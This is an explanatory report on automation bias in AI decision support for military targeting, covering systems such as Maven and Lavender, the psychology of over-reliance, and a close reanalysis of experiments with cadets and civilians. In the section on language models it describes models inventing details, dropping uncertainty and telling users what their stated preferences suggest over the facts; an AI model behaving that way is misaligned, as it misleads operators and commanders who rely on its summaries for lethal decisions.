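# Automation bias in AI decision support for military operators

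## What are military decision-support systems, and what counts as automation bias?

An AI decision-support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to filter, summarise, classify or recommend, but leaves the decision to a person. Armed forces use such systems to sort intelligence, identify objects in imagery and propose targets or courses of action. In this report, an operator is anyone who uses the output, from intelligence analysts and targeting staff to commanders. Automation bias occurs when an operator relies on a system's output more than its reliability and the other available evidence warrant.

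*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates decision-support software to the 1970s, when it relied on complex decision trees. Developers now train models on large collections of data instead of writing the rules by hand, and some vendors add large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to draft briefings and answer questions in plain English.

### Systems in use in 2026

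The largest system with a public record is the Maven Smart System, the US military's AI-enabled targeting and command software, supplied by Palantir. It combines separate data streams and intelligence reports for commanders and speeds up targeting. Pentagon official James Mazol put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). If so, operators may have fewer separate places to check what Maven shows them.

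Claims about Maven's performance mostly concern speed and scale. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that before the 2026 war with Iran, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with 20 people to perform about as well as a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in Operation Iraqi Freedom. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said at the conference Harper covered that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the Iran campaign. That figure comes without an error rate and does not separate targets the software proposed from those people found by other means.

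Israel's forces have used a system named Lavender, which gives each person a risk score based on phone and messaging patterns, social media connections and frequent changes of address. It flags the people with the highest scores for possible lethal action. A companion system, Gospel, does similar work for buildings and infrastructure. Wood and colleagues point out that most public knowledge of Lavender comes from reporters' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, so its details are less well supported than Maven's user numbers. Israel maintains that a human operator must approve any lethal action.

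Ukraine uses Delta, which combines battlefield sensor data, lets units query it and makes recommendations based on it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 announcement by the Ukrainian defence ministry that Delta had reached all levels of the country's forces.

### From sensor to strike decision

These systems differ considerably, but AI can enter a decision at much the same points in each. The policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems* (Rosen and Anderson-Samways) describes a fictional but realistic case that shows most of these points. This section follows one item from that case, a satellite image of vehicles concealed at a site, through the decision process.

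1. Software filters the incoming imagery. Satellites and drones deliver far more frames than analysts can look at, so a model picks out those that seem to matter. An analyst may never open the rest.
2. An object-recognition model labels the shapes in the frame as vehicles, and perhaps as vehicles of a particular type.
3. The system joins the image to other material: an intercepted conversation between enemy commanders, and social media posts in which nearby civilians mention unusual military movement. A language model may then summarise all of it in a paragraph.
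4. The system ranks the site against other candidates. The analyst receives a target list in which each entry has a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm to civilians.
5. The analyst selects the site and asks for strike options. The system recommends combinations of aircraft, or other platforms, and munitions.
6. New intelligence suggests that the vehicles are about to leave. The analyst asks for options that use only forces already on station, and the system returns one whose munition has a larger blast radius, with a new estimate of civilian harm.

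An officer, the authorising commander and a military lawyer now weigh the chance that the target escapes against the added risk to civilians. They make the decision, but they may do so without any of them having seen the original frame, and a mistake made early in the chain can be hard to recognise by the time it reaches them. If the model at the second step labelled farm trucks as missile launchers, the summary, the rank and the strike options would all be based on that mistake, and the commander would see a high-priority target with a confidence level attached.

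Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that decision-support systems structure a decision before the human becomes involved. They are right, but human staffs have also always filtered and summarised information for commanders. Without a software filter, most images would still go unseen, because nobody could look at everything that modern sensors collect. The filtering itself matters less than whether operators treat each output as fallible.

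### Autonomous weapons and the "human in the loop"

A decision-support system only gives advice, whereas an autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This definition comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

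Much of the public debate uses different terms, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches to the directive's categories. A weapon with a human "in the loop" engages only targets that a person has selected. Some guided missiles, for example, steer themselves to a target their operator chose. A weapon with a human "on the loop" can select and engage targets by itself while a person monitors it and can halt it. A weapon with a human "out of the loop" needs no further intervention once someone has activated it.

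US policy does not require a human in the loop. Before the 2023 revision, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, noted that the phrase never appeared in the department's policy. The directive instead requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person can meet that standard by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

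The directive does not cover decision-support systems, because they are not weapons. A strike that a staff plans with Maven has a human in the loop in the everyday sense, since a person approves it. But the phrase does not specify what that person looked at, how long they had, or whether they could realistically have refused, and whether automation bias arises depends on those conditions. Wood and colleagues similarly contrast autonomous weapons, where many of the worries are about the machine's reliability, with support systems, which also raise the worry that people hand over their own judgement.

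CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* disputes this boundary, arguing that software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. The argument has some force. If operators approve nearly everything on a list, the software is in effect selecting the targets, so whether a system only advises depends partly on how operators use it. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. The following month, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still found no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

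### Over-reliance, under-reliance and the errors they produce

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system, and describes two kinds of error that typically come with it. A commission error is acting on wrong advice from the system. For example, an analyst accepts the label "missile launcher" for a group of trucks, and the trucks go on the target list. An omission error is missing something because the system did not flag it. For example, a filter discards an image that shows real launchers, and nobody looks at it. Omission errors are harder to study because they leave no recommendation to compare with the truth.

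Automation bias overlaps heavily with complacency, a concept from aviation research. A complacent operator stops monitoring a system closely because it has usually been right. Automation bias concerns how much weight the operator gives to the system's output rather than how closely they monitor it, though some researchers would merge the two concepts. The reasons people defer to a system include workload and the system's good track record.

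Operators can also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a system's advice when following it would have been better. Kahn and colleagues cite the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say its crew had rejected a correct identification from the ship's combat system. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. No operator does this every time, because nobody knows at the moment of decision whether the system is right.

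### Why following wrong advice is not always bias

Advice is either right or wrong, and the operator either follows or rejects it, which gives four outcomes. The third column of the table below lists Kahn and colleagues' names for these outcomes. The last column lists the question about each that can't be answered from the outcome alone.

| Advice | Operator | Name in Kahn and colleagues | What remains open |
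|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Follows | Correct use | Did the operator have grounds for trust, or only luck? |
| Right | Rejects | Algorithm aversion | Did the operator distrust the system, or hold good evidence against the advice? |
| Wrong | Follows | Automation bias | Did the system's reliability and the other evidence justify following? |
| Wrong | Rejects | Correct reject | Did the operator check, or does the operator reject nearly everything? |

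The names come from an experiment in which military cadets and members of the public had seven or ten seconds to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy by their wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape. They then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers scored every switch to wrong AI advice as automation bias, but only in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice. That restriction makes the scoring more reasonable. However, the researchers also randomised whether the advice was right, so about half of it was wrong, and in some rounds they described the system as having "undergone extensive testing and training", which gave participants who believed the description some reason to defer.

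A hypothetical case helps distinguish automation bias from justified reliance on a system. An operator must decide whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile. Cloud hides the tail, so the operator judges from the wings alone and is 60 per cent confident that the aircraft is friendly. The support system classifies it as hostile. In tests on comparable images, the system was right 90 per cent of the time for both friendly and hostile aircraft.

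Before the advice, the odds of hostile to friendly are 40 to 60. A system with that record is nine times as likely to label a hostile aircraft "hostile" as it is a friendly one, so the advice multiplies the odds by nine, to 360 to 60, or 6 to 1. The probability that the aircraft is hostile is now about 86 per cent, and the operator should change the identification. If the aircraft later turns out to be friendly, the operator has made a commission error, however serious, without any automation bias. An operator who had kept the original identification would have been correct despite giving the system too little weight.

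Without the cloud, the operator can see all three features, which match the friendly type, and on views like this the operator is right 98 times in 100. The same advice then raises the odds that the aircraft is hostile from 2:98 to 18:98, a probability of only about 16 per cent. Switching to "hostile" in this case is automation bias, even if the aircraft turns out to be hostile. If the cloud remains but the system is right only 55 per cent of the time, the probability that the aircraft is hostile is about 45 per cent, and the operator should, narrowly, stay with "friendly".

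An operator shows automation bias when they rely on the advice more than its known reliability and the other evidence warrant. This can be hard to judge, partly because the reliability figure may come from conditions unlike the ones at hand. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns in a report on these systems that AI is prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from its training data. Commanders may also have given the operator a figure that is too high. Kahn and colleagues observe that where standard procedures instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation rather than with a bias in the individual.

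Whether an operator relies too much on advice also depends on the stakes. If there is a one-in-seven chance that the aircraft is friendly, it can be reasonable to label it "hostile", but the risk can still be far too high to justify firing. An operator who sensibly accepts the identification may therefore over-rely on the same advice a minute later by firing without looking for more evidence.

The calculation also assumed that the system's advice and the operator's own view were independent evidence. If both relied on the same half-hidden picture and the same wing shapes, the advice would have added less than the factor of nine suggests, and an operator who applied the full factor would have counted one observation twice. To check this, the operator needs the advice's provenance, the record of where the information came from and what people and software did to it. Technical standards exist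 for such records. In the aircraft example, the record would identify the sensor that took the picture and the model that classified it, and would show whether the operator's own view came from the same frame.

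## How does a recommendation change what an operator judges?

Operators often receive advice before they have formed a view of their own. In the aircraft example, the operator formed a view first and then combined it with the advice. When the advice comes first, it can change which evidence the operator looks for and how much weight they give to what they find. Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms for this and tested them mostly on pilots, doctors and students.

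### Advice as a shortcut

A recommendation gives an operator an answer without the effort of looking for evidence. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues in which an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters complied, although cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. Only a quarter of pilots using a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

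In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues measured both omission and commission errors. They asked 120 senior medical students to prescribe for nine simulated patients, and put one dangerous prescription in each case. In some cases the software gave a correct warning. In others it missed the dangerous drug and gave a false warning about a safe one. The rest had no warning software. The students knew that the alerts were occasionally wrong and should be checked against a drug reference, which they could open from the same screen.

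| Warning software | Cases in which students missed the dangerous drug | Cases in which students left out the safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 7% |
| Correct | 8% | 5% |
| Wrong | 78% | 64% |

Correct warnings prevented most of the errors that students made alone, so a hospital would have good reason to use this software. But students did much worse with wrong warnings than with none. The 78 per cent figure is especially relevant to intelligence work because those students followed no recommendation and instead took the lack of an alert as a sign that the drug was safe. Lyell and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which people who checked less made more commission errors, which is consistent with the shortcut explanation.

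Some students made the opposite mistake and overrode a correct alert (the 8 per cent in the second row), often because the patient was already taking the drug or had a condition it treats.

### Attention moves away from the raw data

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and proposed that complacency and automation bias both depend on attention. They found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. An analyst writing a report while software monitors a drone feed will attend mostly to the report, because the feed seems to be taken care of. Both experts and novices were complacent, and simple practice did not eliminate the problem.

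People can also open the right evidence and fail to take it in. Lyell and colleagues describe experiments in which some participants viewed everything they needed to spot a wrong recommendation and followed it anyway, an effect researchers call "looking but not seeing". An analyst who opens a frame already labelled "missile launcher" may confirm that it shows vehicles without asking what kind they are. A log showing that the analyst viewed the image is therefore much weaker evidence of a check than it appears to be.

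Jovchevski and colleagues, citing Parasuraman and Manzey's review, report that automation bias tends to increase when a system recommends a specific action instead of supporting the user's analysis, and when it gives no confidence level with each answer. By that reasoning, operators are more likely to defer to a list of strike options than to a labelled image.

### Anchoring and shared responsibility

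Anchoring is the tendency to start from the first answer one meets and adjust too little. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, list it among the common mental shortcuts that slow, deliberate thinking can counteract. Confirmation bias is a related tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, point out that it can lead people who are confident in their own judgement and know little about the AI to rely too heavily on a model that agrees with them and to dismiss one that would have corrected them.

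Anchoring is difficult to distinguish from other effects of a recommendation. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong AI suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience read mammograms less accurately. Anchoring would explain that result, but so would too much trust in the software. A cleaner test would give one group the advice before they looked at the image and another group the same advice after they had committed to an answer.

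People may also make less effort when they feel they share a task, as members of a group sometimes do. The analyst may assume that the model has screened the image, the commander that the analyst has checked the model, and the lawyer that both have done their part. Lyell and colleagues worry about something similar in hospitals, where an alert meant to add a layer of defence may instead replace the clinician's own search for errors. There is less direct evidence for this mechanism than for the others. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019), for instance, suggests only that clinicians who stop looking for evidence may be handing responsibility to the machine.

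### Time, workload and the cost of checking

If people follow advice to save effort, they should follow it more when it is harder to check. Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed the research with this in mind in *Automation bias and verification complexity*. They found automation bias in single tasks, although the prevailing view had been that it appears only when people do several tasks at once. The single tasks typically involved diagnosis and made the system's answer complicated to verify. Lyell and Coiera attributed the bias to mental load in general, but cautioned that few studies had tested it statistically against a control condition.

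Bengio and colleagues describe a larger, more recent randomised trial with similar results, in which 2,784 people annotated material with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work. Checking a suggestion can take far more time and effort in a headquarters than in an annotation task. An analyst who doubts a label may have to search another database, ask a different unit for the original recording, or wait hours for a satellite to pass over again.

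The evidence on time pressure and workload is less consistent. Interruptions and longer cases made no difference to automation bias among Lyell's medical students, although the longer cases may not have been hard enough. In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues discuss, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. Time pressure did not make them abandon a correct estimate for wrong AI advice more often, but when they did, it made their answers worse by a larger margin. Time pressure may therefore affect the size of these errors more than their number, at least among experts on this task.

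Motivation also matters. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and asked them questions in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias had experts doing work that fitted their jobs, and the three studies that found bias under those conditions found much weaker effects. Experiments with paid volunteers therefore probably overstate how readily a professional defers. Military operators have expertise and strong reasons to care about the answer, but these help less if they lack the time or access to check it.

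### Why accurate systems can leave more errors unnoticed

People have little reason to check a system that is nearly always right. Romeo and Conti, drawing on Lyell and Coiera's review, call it a paradox that higher accuracy can strengthen trust and so make automation bias more likely. Lyell and colleagues conclude that when a highly accurate system fails, the user will be even less able to notice the failure.

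Operators may check a more accurate system less carefully, and if their checking declines far enough, more errors will get through despite the higher accuracy. Suppose a system makes 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations and operators catch 60 per cent of them, leaving 20. A new version makes only 25 errors. If operators are as careful as before, 10 errors remain. If they catch only 20 per cent, 20 remain, as with the old version, and if they catch even fewer, more remain than before. In general, the number of remaining errors is the number of recommendations times the error rate times the share of errors that operators miss, so halving the error rate helps only if the share they miss less than doubles.

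Some of this relaxation is reasonable. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes models of attention in which people decide whether to look at a source of information by weighing its expected value against the time and effort needed to get it. In the illustration, an operator who checks every recommendation with the same care finds one error in about 33 checks with the old version and one in about 67 with the new. If checks take time away from other work, it makes sense to do fewer of them with the new version. Cutting back becomes automation bias when it goes further than the system's reliability and the stakes justify. Operators can easily cut back too far, because those who rarely check get little evidence of how often the system is wrong.

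Operators may also rely on a system too little after seeing it fail. Romeo and Conti note that failures, especially the first, can sharply reduce trust, and research on algorithm aversion finds that people who have seen a system err often discount it even when it outperforms them. A unit could rely on a system too much for months and then too little after one widely discussed mistake.

### Mental shortcuts or too much trust?

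Researchers disagree about what causes automation bias. In the shortcut account, which Jovchevski and colleagues trace to Mosier, Skitka and their co-workers, operators follow advice to save mental effort, whatever they believe about the system. In the overtrust account, which Jovchevski and colleagues associate with Parasuraman and Manzey, operators follow advice because they think the system is more reliable than it is.

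If operators follow wrong advice to save effort, most of them will never have looked at the evidence against it, and many would have noticed the error if shown that evidence. If they follow it because they trust the system too much, they will do so even after seeing the contrary evidence, and they will make more errors when the system has a better reputation. Jovchevski and colleagues call following advice without consulting contrary evidence "weak" automation bias, and following it despite that evidence "strong" automation bias.

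Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that belief in the superiority of computers was only weakly related to commission errors, which favours the shortcut account. A 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues favours the overtrust account. Participants judged from another player's record whether that player would cooperate with them, and then chose whether to cooperate themselves. Among those who thought the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6 per cent cooperated when they received no advice, but 44 per cent did when advice labelled as an AI's encouraged it. Advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect. These participants had just used the contrary evidence to form their own view, so a failure to look at it can't explain the result.

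Rosbach's pathologists also had their own estimates before they followed the AI. In 67 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, they adopted a recommendation that contradicted their own. The change improved the answer 29 times and replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one 38 times. Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 as strong automation bias. They discuss the objection that the study did not control for the experts' confidence. A pathologist who was unsure and had seen the AI do well might have been right to defer, just as the operator was when cloud hid the aircraft's tail. They reply that trust is too high whenever it exceeds what the system can do, however unsure the user is. That is true of trust in general, but it doesn't establish that each of these 38 decisions was biased. Establishing that would require knowing how reliable the AI and the expert each were on samples of that kind.

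Their example of a hypothetical loan officer is more persuasive. The officer judges an applicant with an irregular income to be creditworthy, but isn't confident. An AI system rates the applicant as high risk. The officer knows that the system's data contain too few people with this kind of income, but defers to it anyway because it has usually been right. In doing so, the officer ignores a specific reason to give this rating less weight.

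Both accounts may be correct, in different situations. In earlier work, Skitka and colleagues found that beliefs about computers strongly predicted compliance when the contrary information was easy to see. They argued that attention and effort matter more when that information is harder to obtain. An analyst who has the label and the original frame side by side is therefore more likely to err by trusting the label too much, while a commander who would have to request the frame from another unit is more likely to err by never asking for it.

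### What the operator never sees

Filtering affects judgement before the software recommends anything. In the prescribing experiment, the students could look up the drug that the software had failed to flag, but an analyst usually can't look up an image that the software has filtered out, because they don't know it exists.

Some of this influence is not automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that an operator is biased only if someone in that role could have recognised the contrary evidence with reasonable effort. If a filter discards the only frame that shows real launchers, and the analyst has no practical way to retrieve it, even a careful, sceptical analyst could report that the site is empty. The software has determined that false conclusion, but the analyst is not biased, because they relied on the system no more than the available evidence warranted.

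An operator who checks a recommendation will often turn to the records closest to hand, which the system may also have used. Suppose a database still lists a warehouse as a military depot, although the army moved out last year, and the system recommends the warehouse as a target. A conscientious analyst looks it up in the same database, finds the entry and approves the recommendation, having confirmed only that the system read the entry correctly.

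The earlier illustration shows how much difference this makes. The system again errs in 50 of 1,000 recommendations, and staff check all 1,000. The catch rates are invented.

| What staff check against | Share of errors caught | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | 60% | 30 | 20 |
| The same outdated record | 10% | 5 | 45 |

The check against the same record still catches a few errors, such as entries the system misread, but it can't catch errors in the record itself. If neither check rejects a correct recommendation, 970 recommendations pass the independent check and 20 of them are wrong, or about 2.1 per cent. With the shared record, 995 pass and 45 are wrong, or about 4.5 per cent, which is only slightly below the original error rate of 5 per cent. A commander who hears only that staff have checked each recommendation can't tell which check they used,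 and may reasonably but wrongly trust the results equally.

More reviewers don't necessarily help. If three people each caught 60 per cent of 50 errors, using separate evidence with unrelated gaps, together they would miss about three. But if all three consulted the same outdated record, and 45 of the errors came from that record, they would miss all 45. Their agreement would look like strong confirmation, although it rested on a single source.

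### What language models add

Language models make it easier to lose track of sources, because they turn many reports into one readable paragraph. Suppose an informant "may have seen" launchers at a site, and a second report repeats the claim. A model might summarise the two as "multiple sources report launchers at the site", which drops the doubt and turns one observation into several. Human analysts make this mistake too, but a model can produce such paragraphs for every entry on a long list, all equally fluent, so the reader gets little sign of which sentences rest on weak evidence.

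A model can also invent details. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 paper on language models in infectious-disease medicine, warned that users easily overlook invented details because people tend to defer to automated aids. Newer models may invent details less often, but operators may then check for them less. Bengio and colleagues add that general-purpose systems often give answers that reflect a user's stated preferences more than the facts. An officer who asks why a site is a launch position may receive a well-written case that it is one, when the answer to a neutral question would have included the doubts.

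There is some experimental evidence that this kind of text changes people's minds. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted towards the model's opinions, both in their text and in their own views. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which physicians who used a language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses even when the model was wrong. Neither study involved military staff, who may be more used to doubting what they read. Still, a staff officer who edits a model's draft assessment is in much the same position as the writers in the first study.

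A model's explanations are not a reliable safeguard. According to *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, explanations can give a false impression of rigour and make users less vigilant, although users in that study thought longer when they disagreed with the model and had an explanation to read. In an older experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues describe, an explanation of why an automated aid might make mistakes increased people's trust in it, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had. Links from each sentence to the original report may be more useful than an explanation, because they make the claim easier to check.

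### Orders, quotas and procedures

People also follow systems they don't trust. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment tools could predict future behaviour particularly well but preferred to use them because doing so reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions. American doctors who depart from the recommendations of NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, may be flagged as overprescribers and could lose their licences. These people may judge the software accurately but defer to it because their institutions make it risky to disagree.

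A quota can have the same effect without any threat. Suppose an analyst must clear 60 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, and an independent check takes half an hour. An analyst who spent the whole shift on checks could complete only 16, and would have to approve or reject the other 44 recommendations unchecked. A more sceptical analyst could reject more of those 44, but would have no better grounds for doing so.

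Jovchevski and colleagues apply this distinction to Lavender. Israeli analysts told reporters that staff sometimes spent only seconds on each name. Other scholars have called this automation bias, but Jovchevski and colleagues argue that operators can't be said to have trusted the machine too much if they had no reasonable chance to verify a name or to act on what they found. They call it wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system instead. If the accounts are accurate, this seems right about the analysts, and it shifts the question of fault to whoever set the pace.

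The two causes often occur together. Someone who has spent months approving recommendations under a quota may stop looking for errors even when there is time. Kahn and colleagues compared Airbus and Boeing cockpits and concluded that interface design also contributes to automation bias, even among highly trained pilots. One way to separate the two causes is to give the same operators more time, access to independent evidence and explicit permission to overrule the system. If they then catch the errors, the procedure was the main problem. If they still approve nearly everything, the problem is at least partly how they judge the advice.

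## What have experiments found about over-reliance in military tasks?

Researchers have tested automation bias less often in military tasks than in cockpits and hospitals, and most military experiments are recent. The work grew out of aviation research. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people who flew a simulated aircraft with and without a computer that monitored its systems. People with the computer missed events it failed to report, and followed its wrong recommendations even when reliable instruments contradicted them. They did worse on the monitoring task than people without the computer.

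Mary Cummings, who studied software for redirecting missiles in flight, added a moral explanation for over-reliance. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe it as "moral buffering" in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, meaning that an operator who follows a machine can feel less to blame if the decision turns out badly. This gives operators a reason to defer that is unrelated to the machine's accuracy. Later researchers have mostly measured how often people follow advice, not whether they do so to feel less to blame.

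### Does knowing more about AI help?

The largest experiment used members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, the aircraft-identification task that Kahn and colleagues later used with military cadets. Participants first practised on five aircraft, with feedback after each one. In most of the ten rounds that followed, they received advice after giving their first answer and could then change it. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the researchers described the adviser as either well tested or still in testing.

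Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most. They based this on the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with slight knowledge of a subject overestimate their understanding of it. Their index of AI background combined each participant's familiarity with AI (how much they had heard or read about it), knowledge (two quiz questions) and experience (programming and use of AI products). The table gives the share of AI-advised rounds in which their model predicts a person will switch.

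| AI background | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The rise and fall fit the theory, but the curve includes every switch to the AI's answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. Someone who follows the AI's advice and corrects a mistake counts the same as someone who follows it and abandons a correct answer. A higher point therefore means more willingness to follow advice, which may or may not be automation bias.

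The evidence for the right-hand end of the curve is also weaker than it looks. The published coefficients give 16 per cent only for a combined score of 1, and nobody scored above 0.9. At 0.9 they give about 19 per cent, almost the same as for complete beginners. Few people scored near that end, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly. The experiment gives reasonable evidence that people with some exposure to AI follow its advice more readily than people with none, but much weaker evidence about experts.

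Most participants were also very bad at the task. They got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, while random guessing would average 2.5. Having just learned that they were doing little better than chance, they had good reason to take advice from almost any source.

### West Point cadets and civilians

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The director of a compulsory international relations course had invited 529 cadets and offered participants a bonus of 0.1 per cent of the course's points. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from the original 2022 survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

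One paper's main result is that cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of the rounds counted, and civilians in 9.0 per cent. The paper also gives rates of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent, which come from a statistical model and have a different denominator.

The researchers used only the easier rounds for this analysis, and each participant had five. Four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so the cadets should have had about 524 easier rounds with AI advice and the civilians about 1,560. Kahn and colleagues report 516 and 1,592, so the headline percentages appear to cover all such rounds. But the advice was right in about half of them, so participants had no wrong advice to follow in those rounds. The model uses only rounds with wrong advice, which roughly doubles the rates.

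| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Rounds in which they followed wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of wrong-advice rounds, if half the advice was wrong | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Estimate from the model | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The model's 870 observations support this reading. Half of the 2,108 rounds would be 1,054, and some participants did not answer all the survey questions the model needs. The higher figures are the better measure of how often people follow an AI when it is wrong.

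The same check casts doubt on the paper's finding about algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that both groups did so far more often than they followed wrong advice. The cadets' figure amounts to 229 rounds. If they received correct advice in about 258 rounds, they would have rejected it 89 per cent of the time.

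That is hard to believe. A cadet could reject right advice by keeping a first answer only if that answer was wrong, and these cadets had identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly. Even with a time limit, they are unlikely to have started wrong in 89 per cent of the easier rounds. The 229 rounds probably include many in which a cadet kept a correct first answer that the AI agreed with. The paper describes the analysis as limited to advice that contradicted the first answer, but the totals are too large for that, because advice that was right at random would have contradicted the first answer in only about half of the rounds.

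Some cadets surely rejected good advice, but these counts can't show how many. Kahn and colleagues also caution that a participant who keeps an answer may be confident in it without particularly distrusting the system.

### Was it military training?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI made the cadets less prone to automation bias, though they say they cannot prove it. The best evidence for their view is that only the cadets seem to have taken account of how the adviser was described, which was the only information participants had about its reliability. Cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. For civilians the figures were 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. The paper's summary statistics show switching at about twice these levels in both groups, so the exact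 rates are uncertain, but the contrast is still informative.

The cadets were also much better at the task, which affects the comparison with the civilians. The civilians got 52 per cent of the practice rounds right, about what they would have got by guessing.

First, it meant that wrong advice contradicted the cadets more often, because wrong advice contradicts a person's first answer only if that answer was right. If both groups did as well in the easier rounds as in practice, wrong advice contradicted about 77 per cent of the cadets' first answers and 52 per cent of the civilians'. On that assumption, cadets followed the wrong advice in about one in ten of these cases, and civilians in about one in three. Both groups probably did somewhat worse against the clock, so these figures are rough, but they make the gap in behaviour wider.

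Second, the civilians had a better reason to defer. Someone who is right half the time should switch to the answer of any adviser they believe is better than chance, while someone who is right 77 per cent of the time should switch only if they believe the adviser is right more often than that. Some of the civilians' commission errors may therefore have been sensible deference by people who knew they were poor at identifying aircraft.

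After adjusting for practice accuracy, age, sex, AI background and beliefs about AI, the researchers estimated that the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 39 per cent of the civilians', with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 19 to 81 per cent. The interval is wide partly because the cadets made so few errors. Five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment probably doesn't remove all of the difference in ability.

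The model provides little evidence that AI education was responsible. Cadets scored higher than civilians on the AI background index (0.41 against 0.25), but the index does not predict whether a person follows wrong advice once the model controls for group. Something else may have protected the cadets, such as practice in making decisions under pressure, the academy's selection of its students, or a habit of taking tests seriously.

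The two samples also differ in date and country. The civilians answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues reply, correctly, that identifying an aircraft is no easier in 2025 than in 2022, but people's willingness to accept an AI's advice may have changed considerably. The civilians also came from nine countries and the cadets from one academy, and the model does not adjust for country. Comparing first-year and final-year cadets in the same month would test the effect of training much better, although the final-year group would be older and would exclude dropouts.

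Even if training explains the whole gap, the effect may not carry over to a headquarters. The participants were cadets, not serving officers, and a wrong answer had no consequences for them. Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with non-commissioned officers and with officers later in their careers, who might do better or worse. Participants also couldn't make omission errors, because they saw every aircraft and gave a first answer for each. And they judged aircraft labels, which are much simpler than a language model's summary of a dozen intelligence reports.

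### When people can see the evidence for themselves

In an experiment at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024, Dobos and colleagues tested whether right and wrong AI labels changed the decisions of 81 trainee officers, which is a direct test of commission errors. Kahn and colleagues ran their West Point study about eight months later, but describe its results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Their study may still be the first to give cadets and civilians the same task.

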